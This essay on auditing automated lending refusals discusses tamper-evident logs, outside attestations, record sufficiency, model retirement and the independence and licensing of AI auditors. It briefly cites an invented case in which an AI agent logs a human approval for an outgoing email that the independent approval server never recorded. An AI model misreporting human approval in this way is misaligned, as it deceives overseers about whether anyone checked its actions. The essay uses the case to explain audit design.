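The lender signs the result with a digital signature, a code that it computes from the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the lender's secret key signed exactly this content, so the lender can't easily disown the record later, but it doesn't show that the figures in the record are true.

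Chaining the records makes it harder to alter old ones. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a small working example. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*th record, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. If someone edits refusal 3,400, its hash and every later hash change. A checking program recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

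A lender that controls the whole log can still alter it. At the end of the year, it could edit refusal 3,400 and recompute the 16,601 hashes from there to refusal 20,000, which would take an ordinary computer less than a second. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, has this weakness and addresses it by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside party. If the lender did this every midnight, it could rewrite the translator's record unnoticed only until the end of March 3.

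*Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, deposits one hash for a whole batch of records. The lender would hash each of the day's records, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. With about 55 refusals a day, the lender could use roughly six hashes to show an auditor that the translator's record belonged to that day's batch, without revealing the other 54. In the EU, if an approved timestamping service seals the batch hash, the law presumes that the sealed data are intact.

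A deposited hash can show that a record was deleted but can't restore it. The lender should therefore also send an encrypted copy of each record to a custodian that it doesn't control.

Months later, the auditor reruns the decision. The archived model, given the same transactions, produces $28,000, and the archived rule, applied to that figure, produces a refusal. This match doesn't prove that the record is unaltered, because a lender could rewrite a record so that it reruns perfectly. A lender could also preserve an unaltered record that nobody can rerun. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which studies logs of AI training, treats an unbroken chain and a successful rerun as separate proofs and warns against merging them into one score.

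The translator's record passes both tests, but the refusal is still wrong. Checking a decision again shows only that it follows from the recorded evidence, which may be false. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its system for approving AI agents' actions.

### Refusals missing from the log

A chain protects only the entries in it. If the lender's software never logs some refusals, the chain has no break and every check still succeeds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that finding such omissions requires a second record that the audited system doesn't write and that must include every relevant action.

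The paper illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves the emails its AI agent sends to outsiders. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent logged a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval. That email alone refutes the claim, even if records for other emails are missing. For a third, the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration, so an auditor cannot tell whether a person approved it. Confirming the claim would take evidence about every email.

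A credit bureau could provide an independent record of the lender's applications, as the mail gateway does for the firm. If the lender must query the bureau before deciding any application, an auditor can match the bureau's list of queries against the lender's log. A query with no matching decision points to an application that the lender failed to record. This check would still miss people whom the lender's website turned away before any query, so the regime has to define when an application begins.

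### Facts from outside the lender

The lender's own software produced the false income figure, so Rhodes's objection to trusting a consent field that an AI agent fills in itself applies here too. The tax authority has its own record of the translator's income and nothing to gain from the refusal. The lender can change its own estimate whenever it likes, but to falsify a figure that the tax authority had signed, it would have to corrupt the authority or steal its key.

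*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept system in which an AI agent asks a central program for permission before taking a high-risk action. The program issues a random identifier for the request and lists the facts required. The agent collects each fact from a separate source, which signs it together with the identifier and an expiry time. The program rejects facts that have expired or belong to another request, then applies a fixed rule to the rest. To prescribe a controlled drug, for instance, an agent would need signed facts from a patient-records system, a drug-interaction checker and a licensing source. Anyone who has the signed facts and the rule can repeat the decision.

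The program denies permission by default, which makes sense for prescriptions but not for loans, where denial itself harms the applicant. The lender would refuse the translator a loan just because a bank never replied. A lending regime should send incomplete files to a loan officer instead. Wu and colleagues classify missing, expired and conflicting evidence separately, and a lender that did the same could report how often each occurs.

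Outside evidence can be wrong too. As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, a signature shows that a source vouched for a fact, not that the fact is true, and facts can change between the check and the decision. A bank could sign an accurate statement of one of the translator's accounts without knowing about the other. The regime should therefore name the acceptable sources, or the lender may use the cheapest one.

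The arrangement also depends on different parties holding different roles. An attester signs a fact, such as the translator's income. A verifier checks the signatures and repeats the evaluation. A relying party acts on the result, as a regulator does when deciding whether the lender may keep using its system. The lender shouldn't be the attester or the verifier for its own refusals, and a credit bureau shouldn't verify refusals that rest on scores it sold.

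*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes letting anyone recompute a verdict from published data, which would reduce the need for a trusted verifier. This is better where the data can be public, but loan files can't be, so most people will depend on a verifier with access to them. Kroehl's company runs a credential system for AI agents and still operates the system's main registry itself.

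### A complete form can be a poor record

Even a correct income figure wouldn't explain why the software read only one account. The auditor needs records from long before March 3 that show who chose the bank feed, how they tested it and whether anybody asked if freelancers use several accounts. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a process that leaves such records "reviewable". They borrow the idea from English administrative law, which treats decision-making as a process that begins well before the decision itself. They want records of how an organisation commissioned, built, used and investigated its system, because many faults begin outside the model. They warn that organisations often don't think to record these things, and that handing over too much material can hide what matters.

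Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asks what the record of a single decision must contain. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it does and does not settle, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes turns these uses into ten questions, such as what material the decision rested on, how the decision-maker applied the rule, and where to send a challenge. The paper also separates four properties that are easy to confuse:

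- **Conformance:** the record has the right format, which a computer can check.
- **Adequacy:** its answers are specific enough to use, which takes a reader to judge.
- **Fidelity:** it is true, which takes evidence from outside the record.
- **Merits:** the decision was right.

A sufficient record must contain enough information for an outsider to check the decision again, and it must accurately show how the decision was made. The decision itself doesn't have to be right, because a good record of a bad decision lets someone find the mistake.

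To test what automatic checks catch, Brandes wrote three synthetic records and made 164 altered copies, each with one defect. The standard format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Three additional checks caught the remaining defects, but their success means little because Brandes designed both the defects and the checks. More importantly, a record that Brandes falsified by changing a split vote to a unanimous one passed every check. Comparing it with a log that the decision-maker didn't write would have revealed the change.

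Brandes also examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to explain why they restricted content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model graded it before Brandes checked the grades. Still, the lender could write "income below minimum" in every record, which would pass a format check but not show the translator which income the lender had counted.

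Staff may also falsify records. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about how record-keeping changes organisations, and found that some employees resist it. Brandes reports that most of the respondents who had noticed a change considered it positive, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, someone changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Depositing hashes outside the company would expose those changes, but not false information entered at the start.

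*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests for the related mistake of assuming that a log can answer an auditor's questions just because it exists. The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases based on eight kinds of record kept by AI agents, such as audit trails and signed chains of delegation. Each kind appears once intact and seven times damaged in different ways, such as with a missing policy or conflicting identities. Only the eight intact cases contain enough evidence to answer the auditor's questions.

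| Method of judging the evidence | Cases wrongly accepted, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Accept if there is a trace of the agent's steps | 48 (75%) |
| Accept if a record has a valid format | 48 (75%) |
| Accept if there is a signed or chained log | 32 (50%) |
| Require four kinds of document | 0 |
| Use a validator made for that kind of record | 0 |
| Solozobov's scorer, which examines eight properties | 0 |

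The percentages depend on the benchmark's design. For each kind of damage, a method wrongly accepted either all eight cases or none, so 75% means that six of the seven kinds of damage were accepted, not that 75% of real logs are inadequate. Solozobov's scorer classified only 56.25% of the individual properties correctly, and on whole cases it did no better than the document checklist. The benchmark is a good reason not to accept a log merely because it exists, but it gives little guidance on what to use instead.

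### When the model no longer exists

Suppose the lender rents a language model to read bank statements. In September, the auditor wants to know whether the model would have found the full $34,000 if given both accounts. The auditor can't tell from the record, because nobody gave the model both in March. If the provider has since withdrawn the model, the auditor may have no way to find out.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines 22 retirements of commercial models by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and the shortest was 3.9 months. The paper also compares the answers of Llama 3.3 70B on 50 approve-or-decline cases with those of GPT-OSS 120B, one of the replacements that the hosting company recommended. The replacement reversed 19 decisions, 18 of them from approval to refusal. The models ran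 with different settings, which may explain part of the difference, and both are now old. But an auditor can't assume that a replacement will answer as its predecessor would have.

Rerunning the same model isn't perfectly reliable either. Siddiqui put each case to each of four models three times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The decision varied in 2% of the combinations of model and case. The wording of the stated reason varied in 40% of the combinations for the two Llama models and 24% for the two GPT-OSS models. A model's own explanation is therefore probably weak evidence of how it decided.

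A lender that owns its model can archive it along with the software needed to run it. A lender that rents one could negotiate access after the model is retired, since, as Ku and Siddiqui note, withdrawing a model from a service doesn't mean destroying it. If the lender can't get that access, it could test variations of each refused application while the model is still available, such as adding a second account or raising the income. This would cost little for a few hundred refusals, but the lender would have results only for the variations it tested before the model was withdrawn.

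### Correct entries, undeclared rule

*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) describes a fault that checking entries one by one would miss. Suppose the regime treats a renumbered or reworded rule as the same rule, and requires the lender to suspend any rule that causes 100 wrong refusals. The declaring authority issues a rule on irregular income in January, renumbers it in April and rewords a sentence in August. The lender's software assigns a new identifier whenever the text changes, and it counts errors by identifier. Each of the three versions causes 90 wrong refusals, so no count reaches 100, although the rule has caused 270 and should have been suspended.

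The log correctly records 90 errors for each of the three identifiers, and the lender never suspends the rule, although it has caused 270 errors in total. The software treats every change of wording as a new rule, but nobody declared that it should.

Case's audit finds this by comparing two ways of grouping the same records:

Declared: {January, April, August}

Implemented: {January}, {April}, {August}

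A component of the software fails if it separates even one pair of records that the declaration treats as the same, such as January and April. A single component doesn't fail for treating two different rules as the same, because another component may tell them apart. If the auditor can't get the necessary facts, perhaps because the operator claims a trade secret, the result is "indeterminate", which Case says nobody should report as a pass.

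Finding more history can turn a pass into a failure even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the log contains rules 12, 30 and 47, and the software treats them as three rules. It passes because nothing in the auditor's files connects them. Then the auditor finds old amendment records showing that the authority renumbered rule 12 as rule 30 and later as rule 47. Under the declaration they were one rule all along, so the software now fails. For a fixed set of records, extra history can only join declared groups, so it can reveal new failures but can't remove old ones. A certificate should therefore identify the history that the auditor examined.

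Case has proved that the comparison works on finite sets of records but hasn't tried it on a deployed system. The audit covers only components that the operator discloses or the auditor finds, and it can miss undisclosed uses of those components.

### Who keeps the log, and for how long

The EU AI Act requires less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, not for other uses such as credit scoring. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. As Zhao and colleagues point out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.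 It also doesn't require chained hashes or a copy outside the company.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. The lender is both. It must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but, as Ku and Siddiqui stress, neither Article 18 nor Article 19 requires anyone to keep the model itself available.

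Six months is too short a retention period for the lender's regime, which covers a year of refusals. If the lender deleted every entry after six months, about 10,000 of its 20,000 refusals, including the translator's, would be missing by the end of the year. The lender should keep each entry until the audit and any appeals have finished.

The argument for deleting sooner is privacy. The lender would otherwise keep bank transactions for longer on twenty thousand people it turned away, and a thief could learn a great deal from those records. Chappidi and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can also extend surveillance, and a log of every loan officer's actions could easily become a tool for managing staff.

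*Mandato* can reduce this conflict by logging a hash in place of a sensitive value. The lender can reveal the value later if an auditor needs it. But a plain hash of an income offers little protection, because a computer could hash every whole-dollar income up to $200,000 in under a second and look for the match. The lender should add a long random secret to each value before hashing it, and destroy the secret when it erases the value.

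*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorizing AI agents' actions, erases old content but logs the erasure and keeps each entry's hash and outcome, so the chain can still be checked. But once the translator's transactions are gone, an auditor can confirm only that the lender refused the loan, not whether it should have. Erasure therefore has to wait until nobody needs to judge the decision again.

Storage costs are a weak reason for keeping less. Even at five megabytes per refusal, enough for several scanned documents, a year's refusals would need 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Collecting outside evidence and writing useful reasons cost more. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that gathering several signed facts may be disproportionate for routine operations, but a refused loan matters enough to justify checking at least the fact that decided it.

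The lender needs its own files to run its business and answer complaints. The declaring authority should appoint a custodian to receive the nightly hash and the encrypted copies, while a separate body, such as the regulator, holds the key. That way, a copy the custodian can't read survives even if the lender deletes its own files.

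## Licensing, choosing and paying the auditor

Even complete records are of little use if the auditor hopes the lender will hire it again. The strongest evidence about this conflict of interest comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

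### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which is supposed to visit in three different seasons, measure the pollution and send its findings to the regulator. For a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, or roughly $800 at the time. Plants that chose their own auditors reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and the researchers heard of reports selling for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably weren't taking the measurements.

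The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new arrangement had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random from the firms that had volunteered. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.

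In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old arrangement, whose auditors had not been warned that this might happen. For particulates (dust and soot), those auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. A barely compliant plant presumably attracts less attention from the regulator than one with violations, and an auditor can invent the figure without visiting the plant. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the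 audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new arrangement cut this false reporting by about 80%, but some continued. Auditors still put 39% of the particulate readings just under the limit, against 14% in the re-checks. Several firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations at the plants where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement didn't come merely from honest firms signing up.

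Plants also polluted less under the new arrangement. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. These plants also risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants less than 1.5 times over.

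Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell from the trial how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor who gets a higher fee can keep the extra money without auditing more carefully, and re-checks are less effective if plants can still look for a lenient auditor.

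In both years, roughly 30% of the eligible plants in the new arrangement still filed no audit, much the same as under the old one. Assigning auditors can make audits more honest, but it doesn't get operators to file audits if they ignore their duty to be audited or think they are exempt.

### What carries over to automated decisions

Auditing automated decisions involves almost the same conflict of interest as rating securities. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one credit rating agency could try another. They report that the leading AI developers choose and pay their own outside evaluators. Employers in New York also choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools.

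Re-checks may work better for loans than for pollution. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, but a recorded evaluation stays the same, so a second reviewer can judge exactly what the first one saw. In an audit of 400 of the invented lender's refusals, about 22 will be wrong, twice the maximum of 11 allowed for a pass. An auditor who wants to please the lender reports 11 and marks the other 11 as correct. If a second reviewer then re-judges a random 80 of the 400 files, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one of the falsified results.

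However, the 80 files would contain only about two falsified results on average, and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about that many. Anyone with the right equipment can measure pollution, but a refusal may depend on whether an applicant satisfactorily explained irregular income. The auditor's supervisor should therefore look for a pattern across several audits. The Gujarat data suggest looking for an auditor whose clients keep passing with 10 or 11 errors.

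Auditing a credit model also takes more preparation than sampling a chimney's emissions. An auditor has to learn how the lender's software, data feeds and rules fit together, and a new auditor every year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings like this. An assignment of two or three years seems reasonable for a lender, with re-checks throughout because a longer relationship gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the client.

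The biggest doubt is whether the regulator will act on the audit reports. If it doesn't, even honest reports might not change the lender's error rate. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. The New York agency that enforces the hiring law has rarely fined anyone.

### Who should pay?

Someone has to pay for the work, and the main choices already exist in other industries.

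| Who pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, which picks the auditor | Hiring audits in New York | The auditor depends on pleasing the operator |
| The operator, when a regulator orders a review | "Skilled person" reviews of UK financial firms | The regulator has to suspect a problem first |
| All operators, through a compulsory levy | Drug companies' fees for US drug reviews | A legislature has to create and protect the fund |
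| The regulator, from taxes | Part of the Health Effects Institute's budget for air pollution research | Taxpayers bear the cost, and politicians can cut it |
| An insurer or customer | Credit ratings that investors buy | The payer looks mainly for its own losses |

Some evidence supports having customers pay the auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. But a loan applicant cannot realistically buy an audit of a lender. A lender that buys its credit model from a supplier could pay for an audit of the model, and it would want to know about good borrowers it was losing, but it would have less interest in errors that cost it nothing.

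An insurer that covers the lender against lawsuits would have a similar blind spot, because it would care only about wrong refusals that lead to claims. Most people who are refused a loan probably never sue, so the insurer could ignore most of the lender's 1,120 wrong refusals without losing money.

When a regulator pays the auditor, the operator loses its financial hold on the auditor, but the number of audits depends on the public budget, and taxpayers cover a cost that lenders create. A regulator can spare taxpayers that cost by ordering a review and billing the firm, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority does, though the authority sometimes lets the firm appoint the reviewer.

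The remaining option is a levy on every operator in the regime. It has to be compulsory, because voluntary funding can leave an oversight body dependent on the company it oversees. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially worth $130 million over six years, to pay for the board that hears appeals about its content decisions. The trust holds the board members' contracts, which protects them from dismissal by Meta, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

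### A common fund for audits

Kalkar and colleagues propose a levy of this kind for AI. A designation body would license qualified auditors and supervise them. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees from companies, then choose and pay the auditor for each job. Neither companies nor auditors would help govern the fund. AI developers would pay first, and businesses that use AI, such as the lender, would start paying as the system grew.

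In outline, the administrator would announce the lender's audit, and qualified auditors would submit plans that set out the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject plans that are technically weak or insecure before comparing prices. The lender could object that the chosen auditor has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it couldn't request another auditor merely because it expects a more favorable report. The auditor would receive its fee in stages as it completes parts of the work, regardless of its findings.

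Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto its use. The reserve could pay for re-checks like those in Gujarat. Other parts would cover public reporting, administration, and grants for better methods and new auditors. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and an outside auditor would check its accounts each year.

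The precedents for a compulsory fund are weak. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies. But the fees pay for the Board's supervision, and the companies still hire their own auditors. US drug companies also pay fees for the review of their products, but the reviewer is a government agency, not a private auditor. In 2013, audited parties hired their auditors directly in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of. The Gujarat experiment is therefore probably the closest test of the fund, and it lasted two years. Several of Kalkar's co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from a compulsory fund, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

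Two details of the plan could be closer to Gujarat's. Where several auditors qualify, Kalkar and colleagues would allow either rotation or competitive selection. Drawing lots is simpler and gives the lender no one to lobby. They would also base payment on whether the auditor followed its approved plan, with later quality reviews affecting its chances of new work. But an auditor can follow a plan carelessly, and Gujarat's accuracy bonus gave auditors a more immediate reason to be careful. Kalkar and colleagues rightly reject extra pay for finding more failures, since that would reward exaggeration. A bonus for agreeing with re-checks avoids this problem, because an auditor has no reason to expect it for inventing faults.

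### Cost, delay and too few auditors

The first objection to a fund is cost. An honest audit can cost much more than a report that nobody expects to be accurate, and the fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants usually paid. Duflo and colleagues estimated the gross cost of the new arrangement at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and they leave out some of the cost of cleaning up.

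Suppose an experienced reviewer costs $100 an hour and takes half an hour to judge one of the lender's files. Judging 400 files would then cost $20,000 and re-judging 80 of them another $4,000, or $1.20 in total for each of the year's 20,000 refusals. Learning the system, keeping the data secure and writing the report might cost several times as much. This still seems affordable for a lender of that size, but a lender that refuses 500 applications a year would have most of the same fixed costs. The sliding scale of fees that Kalkar and colleagues suggest would help, and a regime could also let small lenders that use the same supplier's model share the work of examining it.

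Delay is a more serious problem. Before testing begins, the administrator has to invite plans, check auditors for conflicts and security, choose one and hear the lender's objections. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, so the version to be audited could be replaced before an auditor is chosen. A lender might even prefer the delay if its system could keep running in the meantime. Assigning an auditor for two or three years would avoid most of the delay, since the same auditor could examine each new version without another competition.

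The shortage of auditors is the hardest objection to answer. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI developers and their contractors. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warn of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and the people they evaluate share friends and beliefs about risk. Suppose only ten firms are qualified to audit credit models. If five have recently advised the lender and three are fully booked, drawing lots between the other two provides little protection.

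Higher fees should attract more firms. In both years of the Gujarat trial, more auditors volunteered than it could use, probably because it paid better than the usual market. But the state already had dozens of certified audit firms, and pollution sampling is a well-established skill. Auditing every AI operator in the first year would probably mean accepting many bad audits, so a regime could start with the largest operators. It could also let specialists work together under one accountable firm and use part of the levy to train newcomers.

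### Rules against conflicts of interest

A country that isn't ready for a fund can still restrict the relationship between an operator and the auditor it hires. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, is a useful model. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The platform picks the auditor, but the auditor must meet three conditions designed to protect its independence:

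- It hasn't sold the platform any non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it promises not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
- It hasn't carried out these audits for the platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee doesn't depend on the result.

Article 37 also requires proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics. If the same conditions applied to the lender, a firm that helped design its credit model in November couldn't begin auditing the model in March. It also couldn't sell the lender repairs for faults its audit found.

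The restriction on other services covers only those related to the audit, though. A large consultancy could still earn $200,000 from auditing the lender's model and $5 million from managing its payroll, which would give it a reason to avoid upsetting the lender. Kalkar and colleagues would bar auditors from selling any repair work or advice to the companies they evaluate, as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. They would also exclude individual evaluators who own shares in the company or whose immediate family does.

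A ten-year limit is also long compared with Gujarat's, which was three years. Gujarat's old rules looked strict in other ways too. Audit teams needed specified qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. Auditors working under those rules still produced the false readings in the trial. This is the main reason to doubt that conflict rules are enough while the operator chooses the auditor.

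A ban on contingent fees has a similar weakness. The lender can pay this year's fee in full after a bad report and hire another auditor next year, so the auditor's income still depends on the result even though the contract is lawful. A minimum term would help, especially if the lender needed the designation body's consent to end it early. The ban should also explicitly permit an accuracy bonus from a third party, because that bonus depends on the re-check, not on whether the lender passes.

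### What the American licensing laws require

Several American states have started to regulate AI auditors. Most of their laws and the main federal proposals call a licensed or designated auditor an "independent verification organization". The laws and proposals differ most in whether they require anyone to hire one.

| Law or bill | Who approves auditors | Is an audit compulsory? | Timing | AI covered |
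|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Agency must write its criteria by January 1, 2028 | AI systems and models generally |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, through a public registry | No | Auditors must register from January 1, 2029 | Not limited to frontier models |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Pilot enacted in May 2026 | AI systems |
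| Illinois SB 315 | No body named | Yes, every year | Audits begin in 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| Ohio HB 628 | Attorney General | No | Introduced in December 2025 | Depends on the risks the auditor chooses |
| Great American AI Act | Federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, twice a year | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Large frontier developers |
| FRONTIER AI Act | US Department of Commerce | Yes, twice a year | Introduced in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers |

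The laws and bills that target "frontier" developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, are about catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. The invented lender isn't a frontier developer, so their audit requirements don't cover it, and no other law that could apply to it requires an audit. New York City's hiring law does require audits of everyday decisions, but it doesn't license the auditors.

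California's governor signed both of the state's laws on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The first explicitly does not require anyone to hire an auditor to develop or use AI (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 813*). 2028 is the agency's deadline for deciding how organisations can apply for designation, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose it. Kalkar and colleagues incorrectly describe it as the deadline for organisations to obtain their designation.

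Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The company may pay the auditor "at reasonable market rates", as long as payment doesn't depend on the results. In the Gujarat trial, however, the market rate was lower than the cost of an honest audit, so a rule that only prevents overpayment wouldn't have helped. A minimum fee or a minimum amount of work would have been more useful.

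AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Registered auditors can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it.

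An earlier, stricter draft barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final wording, an auditor could apply for a job at the lender days after finishing its audit. The general rule about employment ties might still cover a clear case of favouritism, but an agency could enforce a fixed waiting period much more easily.

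Connecticut's pilot is smaller. The state may approve up to five organisations, and companies that pass their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The pilot covers systems in use, not only frontier models, so it could in principle produce evidence about lending. But the companies that volunteer will probably be those that expect to pass. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

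Illinois has the opposite arrangement, with compulsory audits but no licence for auditors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the law applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, and must list any conflicts of interest in its report. But the developer still retains the auditor, so "financially independent" presumably means having no stake beyond the audit fee. Auditors would then still depend on the companies they audit for that fee, which is the problem the Gujarat trial addressed.

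Ohio's bill would require auditors to be independent of the AI industry and let the Attorney General revoke a licence when an auditor loses that independence or its methods become obsolete. Under the Great American AI Act, the federal center would write the conflict-of-interest rules itself and could suspend or revoke licences. The Act would also protect auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would take on the work if every missed fault could bankrupt them. But under this rule nobody could sue an auditor for carelessness, so holding auditors to account would depend almost entirely on the center's supervision.

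Another California bill, AB 1018, came closest to making an audit compulsory for the lender. It would require developers of systems that make or facilitate consequential decisions to hire independent auditors. The bill was awaiting a vote in the state Senate when the Assembly committee wrote its analysis for a hearing on July 1, 2026.

### Should licensing wait for better standards?

Business groups object that there isn't yet a profession to license. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405 in a letter, calling today's system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. They argued that auditors should work to standards that companies and courts can rely on, and face consequences for misconduct.

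The New York auditors' disagreements over a simple ratio support part of this complaint. Licensing could make the problem worse if states adopted different criteria. A lender operating in California, Connecticut and Ohio might then need three auditors to examine the same system.

Supporters reply that licensing is how the profession will develop. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the trade groups' letter as evidence that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors, which the two California bills were meant to provide. The Omidyar Network, an investment and philanthropy group, supported a system in which the state sets the outcomes and accredited experts check whether companies achieve them. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that the way to find suitable standards was to build a prototype testing regime and learn from it.

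The supporters have the better case in this dispute, at least for licensing. If licensing waits for mature standards, it might never begin, because auditors have little reason to develop expensive methods before anyone has to use them. But licensing auditors doesn't settle what counts as a good audit, and California's final law does less to settle that than its sponsors intended. The June 2026 draft would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for different kinds of system. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and all the other fields involved. The enacted version has no commission. Instead, the agency must identify existing standards and consult working groups, and applicants propose their own metrics and methods.

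As under Ohio's bill, an operator could then look for the auditor with the easiest test. Kalkar and colleagues offer a sensible compromise, which is to start with the criteria that auditors can already measure reliably and phase in the others as methods improve. A panel can already judge whether the lender's 400 refusals followed the declared rules, so that audit doesn't need to wait until experts agree on how to measure, say, the effect of automated lending on a whole town. States could also recognise one another's licences for the same kind of work, as long as the auditor applied the local rules.

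### Who checks the auditors?

A licence shows that an auditor was qualified when it applied. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body keep inspecting the auditor's work afterwards, much as the accounting oversight board inspects financial audits. Inspectors would select some audits at random and others because the decisions had serious consequences or because there were credible complaints. They would accept each audit, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An auditor that failed repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its licence.

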